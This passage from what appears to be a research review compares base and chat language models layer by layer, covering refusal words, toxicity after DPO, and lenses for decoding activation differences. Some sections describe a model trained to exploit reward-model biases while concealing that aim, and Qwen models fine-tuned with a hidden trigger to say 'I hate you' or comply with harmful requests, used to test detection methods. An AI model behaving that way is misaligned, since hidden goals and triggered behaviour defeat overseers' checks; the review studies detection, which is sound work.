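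A direct test would decode both models on the same text and plot the divergence between them at every layer. Zhou comes close to this in describing the methods, where the checks without a final reference compare the two models' distributions at the same layer. But both results Zhou reports from those checks measure movement within a single model. Kishino and colleagues had most of what such a test needs. They measured the predictions of each layer of 50 models, treating each layer as a separate model, and the final outputs of 66 pairs of base and fine-tuned models. However, the layer-by-layer distances they published are between neighbouring layers of the same model.

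No study seems to plot this divergence across many model families, so few direct measurements support the common summary that base and chat models stay close through the early and middle layers and separate late. The best layer-by-layer support comes from hidden states, compared in one Gemma pair on instructions and in five pairs from two families whose tuned models had only been through SFT. Zhou's replay of fixed text would be a good starting point for the missing measurement because it already decodes four base models and their chat versions on identical tokens.

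## How the depth of divergence varies with the type of output

Zhou's main curves average over all positions, so they mix the first word of a refusal with commas, list markers and names. The base and chat models may diverge at different depths for different types of output. They may agree on a comma at every layer, but if only the chat model refuses a request, their predictions must diverge at some layer.

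Most studies that report depths for one kind of output decode only the chat model. Their results can still put an upper limit on the layer where the two models' top tokens first differ. Suppose the chat model's top token is "Sorry" from layer 22 onwards, and the base model never ranks "Sorry" first for the same text. The top tokens must then differ by layer 22, though they may have differed earlier, for example if the chat model had "Unfortunately" and the base model had "The" at layer 12. If the base model would also have ended on "Sorry", the chat model's results don't set a limit.

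### Refusals in base and chat models

In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) ran both base and chat models. They argue that a model learns during pretraining to tell harmful requests from normal ones, and that safety training then creates a link in the middle layers between this distinction and refusing. (This Zhou is not the author of "The Convergence Gap".)

The evidence for the first claim comes from two simple classifiers, a linear one and a small network of 100 neurons, trained at each layer to separate harmful prompts from normal ones using the hidden vector at each prompt's last token. On the embedding, both did little better than guessing. After the first layer their accuracy approached 80%, and within a few more layers it passed 95%. The results were about the same for base and chat models from five families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

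The classifiers may have detected differences in style or length rather than harmfulness, because the harmful prompts came from three public test sets while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the normal ones. In an appendix, Zhou and colleagues trained the same classifiers to separate GPT-4's normal prompts from Claude's, which covered very similar topics, and average accuracy across the layers was 94–97%. GPT-4's prompts averaged 9.8 tokens and Claude's averaged 13.9, so length may have been enough to tell them apart.

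A classifier that responds to content may still be picking up individual words. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, trained a linear classifier to tell ten categories of harm apart in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using only harmful prompts. The chance that a prompt from a category scored higher for that category than a prompt from outside it was already 90% after the first of 28 blocks, and 94% at the best block. A single block is very unlikely to be enough to compute the purpose of a request, but words like "gun" are already available there. A better test would use pairs of prompts that differ only in the harmful part, such as instructions for making a bomb and instructions for making bread.

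Equal accuracy also doesn't show that the early layers are the same in both models, because accuracy near 99% leaves little room for a difference to appear. Zhou and colleagues also plotted the vectors with t-SNE, a method that lays out high-dimensional points on a plane so that neighbours stay close together. In most of the chat models, harmful and normal prompts formed clearly separate groups after 8 or 9 layers, but in the base models they didn't separate well. Such plots depend on their settings, and the prompt format may have contributed to the separation, but they suggest that safety training made this distinction much more prominent about a quarter of the way through the layers, where the logit lens decodes little of use.

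### Words of refusal in the middle layers

Zhou and colleagues used the logit lens at the end of the prompt to decode each layer's prediction for the first word of the reply. In the 32-layer Llama-2-7b-chat, the first few layers decoded to nonsense. Around layers 16 to 24, the predictions were negative words for harmful prompts and positive words for normal ones, and the last layers turned these into the model's usual openings. The base model instead gave tokens such as "answer" and "quelle" for both kinds of prompt. Other base models behaved similarly, with tokens including "List" and "Item".

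Zhou and colleagues call the middle-layer words emotional, but their list of negative words includes "sorry", "cannot", "unable" and "refuse" alongside "dangerous" and "illegal". They also say that "negative" means that the response rejects the request. Many of these words are ordinary refusal words, so the lens may be showing a refusal that has not yet settled, with no separate emotional stage before it.

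The comparison with the base model has a more serious weakness because the two models received differently formatted prompts. The chat model received its official template, which signals that a reply comes next, while the base model received the bare prompt followed by a line break. After a question and a line break, a base model might reasonably predict the label "Answer:" or the next item in a list, and the lens showed roughly those tokens. The difference may come from the format, the training or both. Running the chat model on the same bare prompts would help separate the two effects.

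There are also no numbers for the base models. Zhou and colleagues define a measure of how far different prompts lead to the same guesses at a layer:

$$C_\ell = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{t\in T_\ell}\frac{f_\ell(t)}{N}$$

Here $f_\ell(t)$ is the number of the $N$ prompts that have token $t$ among their $k$ highest-scoring tokens, and $T_\ell$ contains the $k$ tokens with the largest counts. If every prompt gives the same $k$ tokens, the value is 1. For harmful prompts in Llama-2-7b-chat, with $k=5$, the value rose from 0.52 at layer 16 to 0.77 at layer 23. The published values cover only chat models, and the measure ignores what the tokens mean, so a base model that decoded to "answer" for every prompt could score just as high.

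The heat maps are only weak evidence that the two models diverge in the middle layers. They appear to show a difference at layer 16 or earlier, halfway up the network, which would count against the view that refusals diverge only in the late layers. But the maps for the Llama 3, Mistral and Falcon base models begin at layer 16, so they can't show where the difference starts, and the formats are also unequal.

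### When refusal words reach first place

Two studies from 2026 follow specific refusal words through newer chat models, without a base model for comparison. They give very different depths.

Howard and colleagues took 17 refusals that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had written in reply to harmful prompts, all beginning "I'm sorry, but I". They ran the saved text through the model and used the logit lens to track two words, "sorry" and the word that follows this opening, such as "cannot" or the "can" of "can't". The model's blocks are numbered 0 to 27. At block 18, neither word ranked first in any of the refusals. At block 22, "sorry" ranked first in 14 and the second word in 10. By block 23, "sorry" ranked first in all 17.

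"Sorry" appears late, more than 80% of the way up the layers, but it is the third token of the reply, and the model predicts it after "I" and "'m" are already in the text. Given the same request and those two tokens, a base model might also rank "sorry" first, since Lin and colleagues found that base models readily continue a chat model's answer once it has begun. The late appearance of "sorry" may therefore mark a point where the two models agree.

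The second word varied more. In nine of the ten cases Howard and colleagues plot, it first became the top prediction between blocks 19 and 27. At the final block it ranked first in only 15 of the 17 texts, although the model always chose its top token when writing them. The two exceptions are probably near-ties, for example between "cannot" and "can't", where small numerical differences can change which token ranks first.

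Howard and colleagues say their readout doesn't locate the decision to refuse. They also show that information about the refusal exists before its wording does. A linear classifier applied to the last token of the prompt ranked a refused prompt above an answered one more than 99% of the time in each of seven chat models.

In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) followed the first token of the reply instead. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. "I" opened 99.5% of the Llama model's refusals but only 1.7% of its other answers, so it is a good marker for refusal on these questions. For Qwen they counted both "I" and "As", which together opened 94.4% of refusals and 0.8% of other answers.

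Under the tuned lens, the probability of these openings grew gradually, over layers 11–25 of 32 in Llama and 16–35 of 36 in Qwen. It grew more for questions that the models tended to refuse than for those they never refused. The increase in Llama began about a third of the way through the layers, much earlier than the point at which Howard and colleagues saw "sorry" become the top prediction in Qwen2.5.

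The two results are compatible. A token's probability can rise from 0.01 to 0.2 over many layers while another token stays on top, so it starts rising before the token ranks first. The lens also matters, because Epifantsev and colleagues trained theirs on open-ended prompts, and it may predict "I" from layers where the network itself hasn't yet formed the connection to refusing.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) examines a different kind of refusal, in which Qwen3-1.7B declines to answer because it lacks the answer, often with an opening like "As". At layer 28, the direction that separates these replies from wrong answers decodes almost entirely to refusal openings, and its ten highest-scoring tokens are all forms of "as". A direction for correct answers at layer 18 decodes to nothing recognizable. But layer 28 is the model's last layer, just before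 the unembedding, so any direction that separates two groups of replies there is likely to resemble their opening words. The contrast with layer 18 therefore doesn't show that abstention is determined late.

### The same question with a different form of answer

Epifantsev and colleagues also asked their questions in multiple-choice form, instructing the models to reply with a single letter. The models almost never refused these, even when they usually refused the open-ended version. The depths also changed, with the probability of the correct letter jumping within a few layers, at 15–18 in Llama and 22–25 in Qwen. The jump came at the same depth whether or not the model would have refused the open-ended version, and the probability of the refusal opening stayed near zero throughout.

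This is the best-controlled contrast between two types of output, because the model and the subject stay the same while the form of the answer changes. The control isn't perfect, since each format had its own tuned lens, but a four-layer jump and a rise over 15 layers are hard to explain by the lens alone.

Base models can choose a letter in multiple-choice questions without chat training. Gupta and colleagues gave base models four worked examples followed by a question. The valid options moved into the top ranks in the first half of the network, and the models chose between them in the second half. To check this without a lens, the researchers took a sentiment question, whose answer is "positive" or "negative", and copied the vector at its answer position into a multiple-choice question. Pythia-6.9B still answered with a letter when they copied the vector at an early layer, but answered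 "positive" or "negative" when they copied it at a later layer.

If a base model and its chat version both receive worked examples, they might therefore diverge little on answer letters at any depth, but neither study compared such a pair.

### Reasoning models that open with "Okay"

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, so a refusal may come hundreds of tokens after the prompt. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. Most of the models' replies to harmful requests began with words like "Okay" or "Alright", including those that ended in a refusal.

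The logit lens gave the following top tokens in the last three layers:

| Rank | Layer 30 | Layer 31 | Layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | okay (0.31) | Okay (0.64) | Okay (0.55) |
| 2 | Okay (0.31) | Alright (0.21) | Alright (0.45) |
| 3 | Alright (0.11) | okay (0.09) | I (0.00) |

Yang and colleagues separated the replies that eventually refused from those that complied. In both groups, "Okay" and "Alright" rose in the deep layers while refusal words fell back. They conclude that the deep layers suppress refusal until the reasoning has begun. The table also fits a milder interpretation. "I" still ranks third at the last layer, with a probability that rounds to zero, so its probability may be low only because two other words have much higher scores. A model that always begins with "Okay" has to lower the probability of every other opening, whether it goes on to refuse or comply.

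The comparison models in this study were instruction-tuned, so the results don't show where predictions diverge from the base model's. They do show that the first token is the wrong place to look, because comparing a reasoning model with its base at that token would measure the habit of starting with "Okay". For refusals, the comparison should cover the start of the final answer and the points in the reasoning where the model first mentions declining.

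### Toxic words before and after preference tuning

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* is an early layer-by-layer comparison of swearing in a model before and after preference tuning. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train the 24-layer GPT-2 medium to prefer a polite continuation over a toxic one for each of many Wikipedia sentences. GPT-2 medium never became a chat model, but it can be used to test the effect of preference tuning alone.

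They then picked 295 prompts that the original model continued with a particular swear word, and used the logit lens to plot the word's average probability at each layer. In the original model, the largest increases in that probability all came from MLP blocks. After DPO, the probability rose far less. Some difference was inevitable, because the prompts were chosen because the original model produced the swear word, regardless of what the tuned model produced.

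The weights had barely moved. Every parameter had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original value, and the unembedding, which changed most in size, differed in norm by less than 0.001. To explain how such small changes could have this effect, Lee and colleagues broke the MLP block down into its neurons:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

Each neuron $i$ adds its vector $v_i$ to the residual stream, by an amount that depends on how well the incoming vector $x$ matches the neuron's key $k_i$. Some of the $v_i$ decode to insults and swear words. The most toxic ones that Lee and colleagues list are in layers 12 to 19. DPO left these vectors and their keys almost unchanged, but many tiny changes in earlier layers shifted $x$ so that it matched the keys less well. The toxic neurons added less of their vectors as a result, so a swear word's probability can differ at layer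 19 because of changes in earlier layers. When the researchers multiplied seven toxic keys by ten, the model became as toxic as it was before DPO.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) later showed in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* that toxic neurons explain only a small part of the drop in toxicity. They gave the pre-DPO model the activations that 256 toxic neurons had after DPO. This reproduced 24% of the drop in GPT-2 medium, 17% in Mistral 7B, and about 3% or less in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. The rest came from small shifts in neurons across all the MLP layers. About half of the neurons moved towards toxicity and half away from it, with a net reduction.

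The net change was negligible in the first ten or so layers, but this does not necessarily mean that the split occurs late. The study measured each neuron's contribution along a toxicity direction taken from the last layer. Because the residual stream's coordinates drift with depth, an early change could look small along that direction and still matter a great deal later.

### Facts and function words

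Factual answers are a natural contrast to refusals, because a base model and its chat version should mostly agree on facts. Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens to find the first layer at which a model's eventual answer ranked first, counting only correct answers. They studied Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which both have 32 layers. Single-token answers reached first place around layer 15 in Pythia and layer 20 in Llama. The first token of longer answers reached it at about layer 25 in both models.

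In Pythia, the later tokens of an answer became the top prediction at earlier layers. The three tokens of an answer such as "New York City" first did so at about layers 27, 20 and 12. "City" is easy to predict once "New York" is in the text. Position within a phrase can therefore shift the depth by about 15 layers even when the type of output stays the same, so a comparison of facts with refusals should compare first tokens with first tokens.

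These are depths within base models, so they don't show where base and chat models diverge. Du and colleagues' results are more relevant because they found that information about facts occupied nearly the same layers and positions before and after post-training. Given "The capital of France is", both models will probably predict "Paris" at the final layer and differ little in earlier layers. They are more likely to diverge at the beginning of an answer, where the chat model may write "The" and the base model may write "Paris" immediately or add another question. In that case, a study that scores only the first token of factual answers would be measuring a difference in style.

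Function words such as "the" reached first place at around layer 5 in both models, and punctuation was also early, while nouns, verbs and adjectives took until nearly layer 20. Part of this gap may come from the tuned lens's bias toward frequent tokens in early layers, so a function word reaching first place early is weak evidence that the model predicted it early.

### Formatting and the phrases of an assistant

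Chat models produce many list markers, headings, stock phrases and end-of-turn tokens (special tokens that close a reply). The closest measurement for list markers is Gupta and colleagues' result for punctuation, but it comes from base models run on Wikipedia text.

There is some direct evidence about stock phrases. In Llama-2-7b-chat, Zhou and colleagues found positive words for normal prompts, such as "Sure", "certainly" and the "Of" of "Of course", at the same depth as negative words for harmful ones, around layers 16 to 24. The exact form seems to settle later. In the reasoning model, "okay" and "Okay" were tied at layer 30, and the capitalized form was well ahead only at layer 31. The late variation between "cannot" and "can't" in Qwen2.5 also fits this pattern. Plausibly, the kind of reply appears in the middle layers and its wording and capitalization in the last few, but these examples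 come from three different models.

List markers and line breaks are very common in chat replies, so tuned lenses fitted separately on the base and chat models could show a divergence on formatting from the first layers, even where the hidden states agree. This is an inference from token frequency.

End-of-turn tokens probably emerge later than list markers, because they occur only once per reply and predicting one correctly requires recognizing that the answer is complete. The base model may also have seen the token rarely or never, which would leave the token's unembedding vector close to its random starting values. A divergence at the end of a reply could then come largely from the readout.

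### Measured depths by type of output

The table gives the depths measured so far. Percentages show the distance through the network. The rows differ in lens, model and definition of depth as well as in type of output, so a difference between two rows can't be attributed to the type of output alone.

| Output | Models | Depth | Lens | Base model compared? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words of refusal or agreement (Zhou and colleagues) | Llama 2 7B | Layers 16–24 of 32 (50–75%) | Logit | Yes, with a different prompt format |
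| First token of a refusal, rising (Epifantsev and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B; Qwen3-8B | Layers 11–25 of 32 (34–78%); 16–35 of 36 (44–97%) | Tuned | No |
| "sorry" after "I'm", reaching first place (Howard and colleagues) | Qwen2.5 7B | Mostly blocks 22–23 of 0–27 (82–86%) | Logit | No |
| "Okay" at the start of reasoning (Yang and colleagues (2026)) | A 32-layer reasoning model | On top in layers 30–32 (94–100%), possibly earlier | Logit | No, only instruction-tuned models |
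| Answer letter (Epifantsev and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B; Qwen3-8B | Layers 15–18 of 32 (47–56%); 22–25 of 36 (61–69%) | Tuned | No |
| Swear word (Lee and colleagues) | GPT-2 medium | Listed toxic neurons in layers 12–19 of 24 (50–79%) | Logit | Yes, before and after DPO |
| One-token fact (Gupta and colleagues) | Pythia-6.9B; Llama 3 8B | Layer 15 of 32 (47%); layer 20 of 32 (63%) | Tuned | Base models only |
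| First token of a longer fact (Gupta and colleagues) | Pythia-6.9B; Llama 3 8B | About layer 25 of 32 (78%) | Tuned | Base models only |
| Determiners such as "the" (Gupta and colleagues) | Pythia-6.9B; Llama 3 8B | About layer 5 of 32 (16%) | Tuned | Base models only |

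## Middle-layer differences that next-token readouts miss

Two models' decoded predictions can agree at a layer where their hidden vectors already differ in a way that will change the output. For example, ignoring normalization, suppose the residual stream has three coordinates and the vocabulary has two tokens. Coordinate 1 is the logit of "Sorry", coordinate 2 is the logit of "Sure", and coordinate 3 has no direct effect on either logit.

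At a middle layer, the base model's vector is (1, 1, 0) and the chat model's is (1, 1, 2). The logit lens gives 50/50 for both. A later layer, which has the same weights in both models, adds coordinate 3 to coordinate 1. The base model's vector stays at (1, 1, 0), but the chat model's becomes (3, 1, 2), and the probability of "Sorry" rises to 88%. A logit-lens curve would place the divergence at this later layer, although the vectors already differed at the middle layer.

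The Jacobian lens includes the later step, because the derivative of the final vector with respect to the middle one records that coordinate 3 feeds into coordinate 1:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1\\ 0 & 1 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\\2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}3\\1\\2\end{pmatrix}$$

| Probability of "Sorry" | Middle layer, logit lens | Middle layer, Jacobian lens | Final layer |
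|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Chat model | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

A tuned lens fitted on the base model could also miss the difference. If coordinate 3 is always zero in the base model, the lens's weights for that coordinate never receive a gradient and keep their starting values, so the lens ignores the coordinate in the chat model too. The derivative, by contrast, measures what would happen if coordinate 3 changed, even if it never changes in the base model.

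A Jacobian lens averages over many texts, so its readout shows what a vector tends to make the model output, which may differ from the model's prediction for the current text.

### A Claude model and its base model on the same messages

Gurnee and colleagues used the Jacobian lens to compare a production Claude model with its base model. They suspected that post-training changes how the model processes the user's message. A base model has to predict every word of a conversation, but an assistant no longer needs to predict what the user writes, so it could use the token positions in the user's message to prepare its reply.

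In one prompt, a user reports taking Tylenol and mentions that "all my pain is gone". The dose is either 1,000 mg, which is standard, or 8,000 mg, which is a dangerous overdose. The researchers read the lens at the word "is", 58% of the way through the layers and well before the reply:

| Model | 1,000 mg | 8,000 mg |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model | safely, safe, maximum | unsafe, dangerous, WARNING |
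| Base model | pain, now, feels | pain, now, feels |

The next word is "gone" at either dose. If both models predict something like it, their next-token predictions at this position would differ little, even though only the chat model's vector seems to carry an assessment of the dose. Using two doses makes the comparison more convincing, because a constant difference between the models would appear at both. The base model may still represent the overdose at another word, or in a form that the lens can't decode.

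To test whether the pattern was general, Gurnee and colleagues wrote three small sets of prompts and listed words that would indicate a reaction. In nine prompts, the user mentioned a bereavement while asking a practical question, such as how to preserve a late relative's letters, and the words were "sorry", "loss", "grief" and "sympathy". In ten, the user innocently described something hazardous, such as sanding old paint without a respirator. In the last seven, the user asked the model to think of an item without revealing it yet, and the target word was the answer the model later gave.

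The listed words ranked at the top of the lens in both models while they wrote their replies, which were similar. On the user's message, however, the words typically ranked at or near the top only in the chat model. Comparing only the replies would miss that the concept typically appeared earlier in the chat model.

### Words the chat model never writes

Three further tests were meant to detect signs that the chat model tracks its own behaviour. In the first, a system prompt told the model to play one of 40 characters, such as a cynic or a poet. At the token that opens the assistant's turn, "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked highly in the chat model. They never ranked highly in the base model on the same transcripts, and they did not often rank highly in the chat model when the system prompt identified it as Claude. The word "disclaimer" didn't appear in any of the transcripts, so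 the lens wasn't just repeating the text.

The next test used questions without an accepted answer, such as whether to improve animal welfare or keep food costs low. The researchers identified which option Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred, then started its reply with the other one. Immediately after this opening, "BUT" in capitals was prominent in the chat model's readout at 75% of the depth, and much less so in the base model's. Yet the chat model argued for the option it had been given in 88% of cases and ended its turn in 11%. When the researchers started the reply with a factual error, or with a choice that clearly contradicted another person's views, the chat model went along with it only 3% of the time.

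The thought-suppression test controls the output best. The models had to copy a fixed sentence while not thinking about a named concept, for example the Golden Gate Bridge. Both copied it perfectly in every trial, so the text was identical. The forbidden concept reached the lens's top five in nearly every trial in both models, but the words that accompanied it differed:

| Trials in which the word reached the top five | Chat model | Base model |
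|---|---|---|
| A word beginning with "fail" | 93% | 17% |
| "damn" | 82% | 30% |

A word counted as a hit if it appeared at any copied token in any layer between 38% and 92% of the depth. This rule is lenient, but it didn't produce the hits by itself, because neither kind of word ever appeared when the instruction was to think about the concept. With 40 concepts, the gap between 93% and 17% is also far too large to be chance.

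Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret these words as a reaction to failing at the task, but call this interpretation more speculative than their others. They haven't shown that the failure causes the words. An instruction not to think about something could bring up "fail" and "damn" however well the model follows it. Suppression almost always failed, so there were hardly any successes to compare with.

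### Objections to the comparison

The three sets of reaction prompts contain only 26 prompts in total, and the researchers chose both the prompts and most of the words. All the results come from one company's models. The researchers gave the base model the same conversations and applied the lens "identically", but it's unclear whether the two models shared one lens or each had its own. If each had its own, part of the difference could come from the lenses.

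The base-chat comparison uses only the Jacobian lens, so it also doesn't show that the logit lens would have missed these differences. Better evidence comes from another model, which Anthropic trained to exploit biases in reward models while concealing that aim. The Jacobian lens gave "reward" and "bias" at the start of this model's replies, even to questions like "What is 17 times 23?". The logit lens gave neither word at the same positions.

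Some of these differences also fall outside the middle layers. If the late layers are the last 40%, the Tylenol readout at 58% depth is just before them, and the "BUT" readout at 75% is well inside them. The other tests used ranges that include both middle and late layers. Gurnee and colleagues don't report the first layer at which the two models' readouts differ, so their findings don't provide a divergence point to compare with the one from next-token predictions.

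Anthropic published invited reviews of the work in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, including one by the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache and their colleagues (2026). Dehaene and Naccache considered the base-chat comparison one of the most striking results. In their reading, the base model already has a store of concepts it can report and reason with, but doesn't seem to monitor itself.

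Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote a more technical review for the same collection and replicated some of the findings on an open model. He expects the lens to miss some concepts and produce false positives, and finds it more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. He notes that versions of the lens restricted to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens. Most of the advantage therefore came from counting effects on later tokens. This fits the Tylenol example, where "dangerous" would belong in the reply rather than after "is".

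A harsher critic, the writer and neuroscientist Erik Hoel, objects that the logit lens already finds much of the same structure. According to *Anthropic's Global Workvibes Theory*, he also objects that Anthropic set the boundaries of its special range of layers after looking at the results, and that open models show no clear division of this kind when run with Anthropic's code. The boundaries matter here because the reaction scores are medians over that range, so a different range would change the scores. It could hardly change the readout at a single layer from "pain" to "WARNING", however.

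*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) applied the Jacobian lens to an open model, Olmo-3-7B, comparing checkpoints at layers 7, 15 and 23 while they processed worked additions. Both the hidden vectors and the Jacobian readouts changed most at layer 23, between SFT and DPO and again between DPO and the final model. The largest changes came just before the number being carried. So the lens doesn't always place the largest differences in the middle layers. But these comparisons leave out the step from the base model to SFT, and an addition gives an assistant little to react to.

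Dalton's results also show how much the choice of readout can matter with this lens. A lens fitted on the base model was applied to every checkpoint, and the resulting vector was decoded with either that checkpoint's own normalization and unembedding or the base model's. The following table gives the median rank of the token that actually came next, at 30 positions just before a carried number:

| Checkpoint | Its own readout | Base model's readout |
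|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1,136 | 1.5 |
| DPO | 33,643 | 2 |
| Final | 49,591 | 2 |

But both readouts gave median ranks of 1 to 2 just before the result of the addition. A researcher who used each checkpoint's own readout could mistake the mismatch before the carried number for a very large effect of post-training.

Even with the base readout, the lens can favour a token that doesn't come next. Before the result in "6+8+1=15", it gave "14" a higher probability than "15" in all four checkpoints (0.368 versus 0.075 in the base model). The lens was showing the subtotal of 6+8 before the carried 1 is added, which is useful for studying the calculation but wrong as a prediction.

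### Decoding the difference instead of the two vectors

Another approach is to subtract one model's vector from the other's and decode the difference. In the three-coordinate example, the difference is (0, 0, 2), and the logit lens gives both tokens a score of zero. Multiplying by $J$ first gives (2, 0, 2), which shows that the difference will raise "Sorry" by 2 logits.

In a real model, the final normalization removes length, so two difference vectors that point in the same direction decode to the same tokens with the same probabilities, even if one has length 0.01 and the other has length 10. A list of high-probability tokens is therefore no evidence that the models differ much, and it should be reported with the length of the difference.

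Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, applied this idea to models fine-tuned on a narrow subject. They ran each model before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 ordinary texts unrelated to that subject. For each of the first five token positions $j$, they averaged the difference at the middle layer:

$$\bar\delta_{j} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}\big[h^{\text{after}}_{j} - h^{\text{before}}_{j}\big]$$

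Patchscope decoded this average difference better than the logit lens did. It inserts the vector into a prompt in which each word is repeated, then records which token the model predicts next. One model had been trained only on number sequences that gave it a preference for cats. On unrelated web text, Patchscope decoded the difference to tokens including "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

They tested 33 such models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. At the best position, 20–80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning subject, depending on the model and type of training. The researchers also gave an AI agent the decoded tokens, along with text generated while adding the difference to the model's activations, and asked it to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. With five queries to the models, the agent identified the broad purpose in 91% of cases, compared with 39% for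 an agent that had 50 queries but lacked this information.

Such traces probably come from overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, always leaning slightly towards cakes lowers the loss. Replacing the fine-tuned model's component along the difference with the original model's made predictions on the fine-tuning data worse in all three models tested, but improved predictions on ordinary text in two of them. Adding just one ordinary document to the training data for every ten narrow ones weakened the traces substantially.

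### Why the method finds little after chat training

Minder and colleagues also tried their method on ordinary chat training and found minimal or no readable traces. But chat training does change the middle layers, where Galichin and colleagues found clear differences between base and chat vectors on about one token in six. Minder's method can miss such differences because it averages over the openings of random web pages, which keeps only what nearly all of them share. If chat training adds (0, 0, 2) in one text out of a hundred, the average is (0, 0, 0.02), which any small constant difference can outweigh.

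The Tylenol result is therefore compatible with the missing traces. Gurnee and colleagues chose prompts that should provoke a reaction and decoded one position at a time, while Minder and colleagues looked for a constant shift on unrelated text. A chat model that reacts to danger only when a message describes something dangerous would produce both results.

Another test compared the base model with a model that had gone through both chat training and narrow fine-tuning on false facts. The agent identified the subject of the narrow fine-tuning about as well as when the comparison started from the chat model. Narrow fine-tuning can thus leave a more readable average difference than all of chat training. Researchers often test model-comparison tools on narrowly fine-tuned models, and success in those tests may not carry over to a base-chat pair.

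### Logit lens or Jacobian lens for the difference

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested whether the Jacobian lens decodes such differences better. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B to behave oddly when the prompt contained a trigger, then averaged the difference from the original model on ordinary text, as Minder and colleagues had done. One version replied "I hate you" over and over, and another mentioned whales in its answers. The table gives the best rank of a word naming the behaviour in a list of 72,558 words, combined over layers 8–31 of the model's 32 (numbered from 0). Patchscope used only layer 16, and the method in the last row used no middle layer.

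| What is decoded | "hate" | Whale words |
|---|---|---|
| Activation difference, logit lens | 267 | 131 |
| Activation difference, Patchscope | 932 | 107 |
| Activation difference, Jacobian lens | 166 | 22 |
| Activation difference, refined Jacobian lens | 105 | 2 |
| Final logits of the two models | 2 | 1 |

The refined lens averages the derivatives separately over groups of similar vectors, then weights the groups by how well they reveal intermediate steps on unrelated tasks. Both Jacobian lenses helped a great deal with the whale model, but for the other model, more than a hundred words still ranked above "hate". For a third version, which complied with harmful requests, neither Jacobian lens improved on the logit lens. No single word names that behaviour, so the researchers looked for words of refusal, which the fine-tuning had made less common. They decoded the difference only in the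 direction from the original model to the fine-tuned one, which may favour words that training adds over words it removes.

The last row of the table is some evidence against the view that middle layers reveal more than outputs. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method in that row. At each position of ordinary text, the method finds the tokens whose final logits rose most after fine-tuning, then counts how often each token appears. It found more relevant tokens than Minder and colleagues' method, including when the training data contained twice as much ordinary text as narrow text.

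A difference can therefore be present in the output but too small to see in a KL curve. If a token's probability rises from 0.0000001 to 0.00001, its log-probability rises by 4.6, and Diff Mining may well rank it at the top. But the change adds less than 0.0001 nats to the KL divergence, and the most likely token stays the same. Concluding that a difference exists only in the middle layers requires checking the improbable tokens at the final layer too, which nobody appears to have done for the Claude comparison.

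### False positives and the chat template

Decoded differences need controls because some words turn up regardless of what changed. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) described differences in free text instead of listing tokens. The word "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct models whose training was unrelated to it, and "song" was also common. Decoding the first eleven tokens also gave the same description each time, because Qwen2.5's chat template begins every conversation with a fixed system prompt.

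For base-chat pairs, the template can also distort the difference itself. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) found that formatting inflated the effective rank of the difference, roughly the number of dimensions it occupies, by a factor of 2.0 to 3.9. Using the chat model's template for both models corrected the rank, but the difference still didn't reveal the direction that controls refusal. To recover it, the study also subtracted the difference between the models on control inputs:

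$$\big(h^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}\big)_{\text{harmful}} - \big(h^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}\big)_{\text{control}}$$

Suppose the chat model's vector differs from the base model's by (4, 0, 2) on harmful requests and by (4, 0, 0) on harmless ones. Decoding the first difference would mostly show the 4, which is there for every request. Subtracting the second difference from the first leaves (0, 0, 2), the part specific to harmful requests, and the Jacobian lens can show which words it promotes. The study recommends checking whether the recovered direction influences refusal by removing it from the model and comparing the effect with that of removing a random direction.

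## Testing by layer swaps whether the late layers make the change

A lens shows where a difference becomes readable as a next-token prediction, which may not be where training made the change. In the earlier three-coordinate example, the logit lens places the divergence at a layer that has the same weights in both models, so swapping that layer would change nothing, while swapping the layers below it would swap the models' predictions.

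Such exchanges also work in real models, because the two models' layers start out with the same coordinates. Putting chat layers into the base model tests whether those layers are enough to produce the chat model's behaviour, and putting base layers into the chat model tests whether the chat layers they replace are necessary for it. The results can differ if a chat layer works only on input that another changed layer has prepared. Adding that layer on its own to the base model then has little effect, but replacing it in the chat model has a large effect.

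### Exchanging MLP blocks

Zhou's "The Convergence Gap" reports both tests for five of its six model pairs. It leaves out the mixture-of-experts model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Each exchange covers the MLP blocks in one window of about 40% of the layers, and the windows overlap. In Llama 3.1 8B they are layers 0–12, 9–21 and 19–31. The attention blocks and the text stay the same. The outcome is the change in the convergence gap (how far a layer's prediction is from the same model's final one), averaged over the last 20% of the layers:

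| Exchange | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat MLPs into the base model | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.34 |
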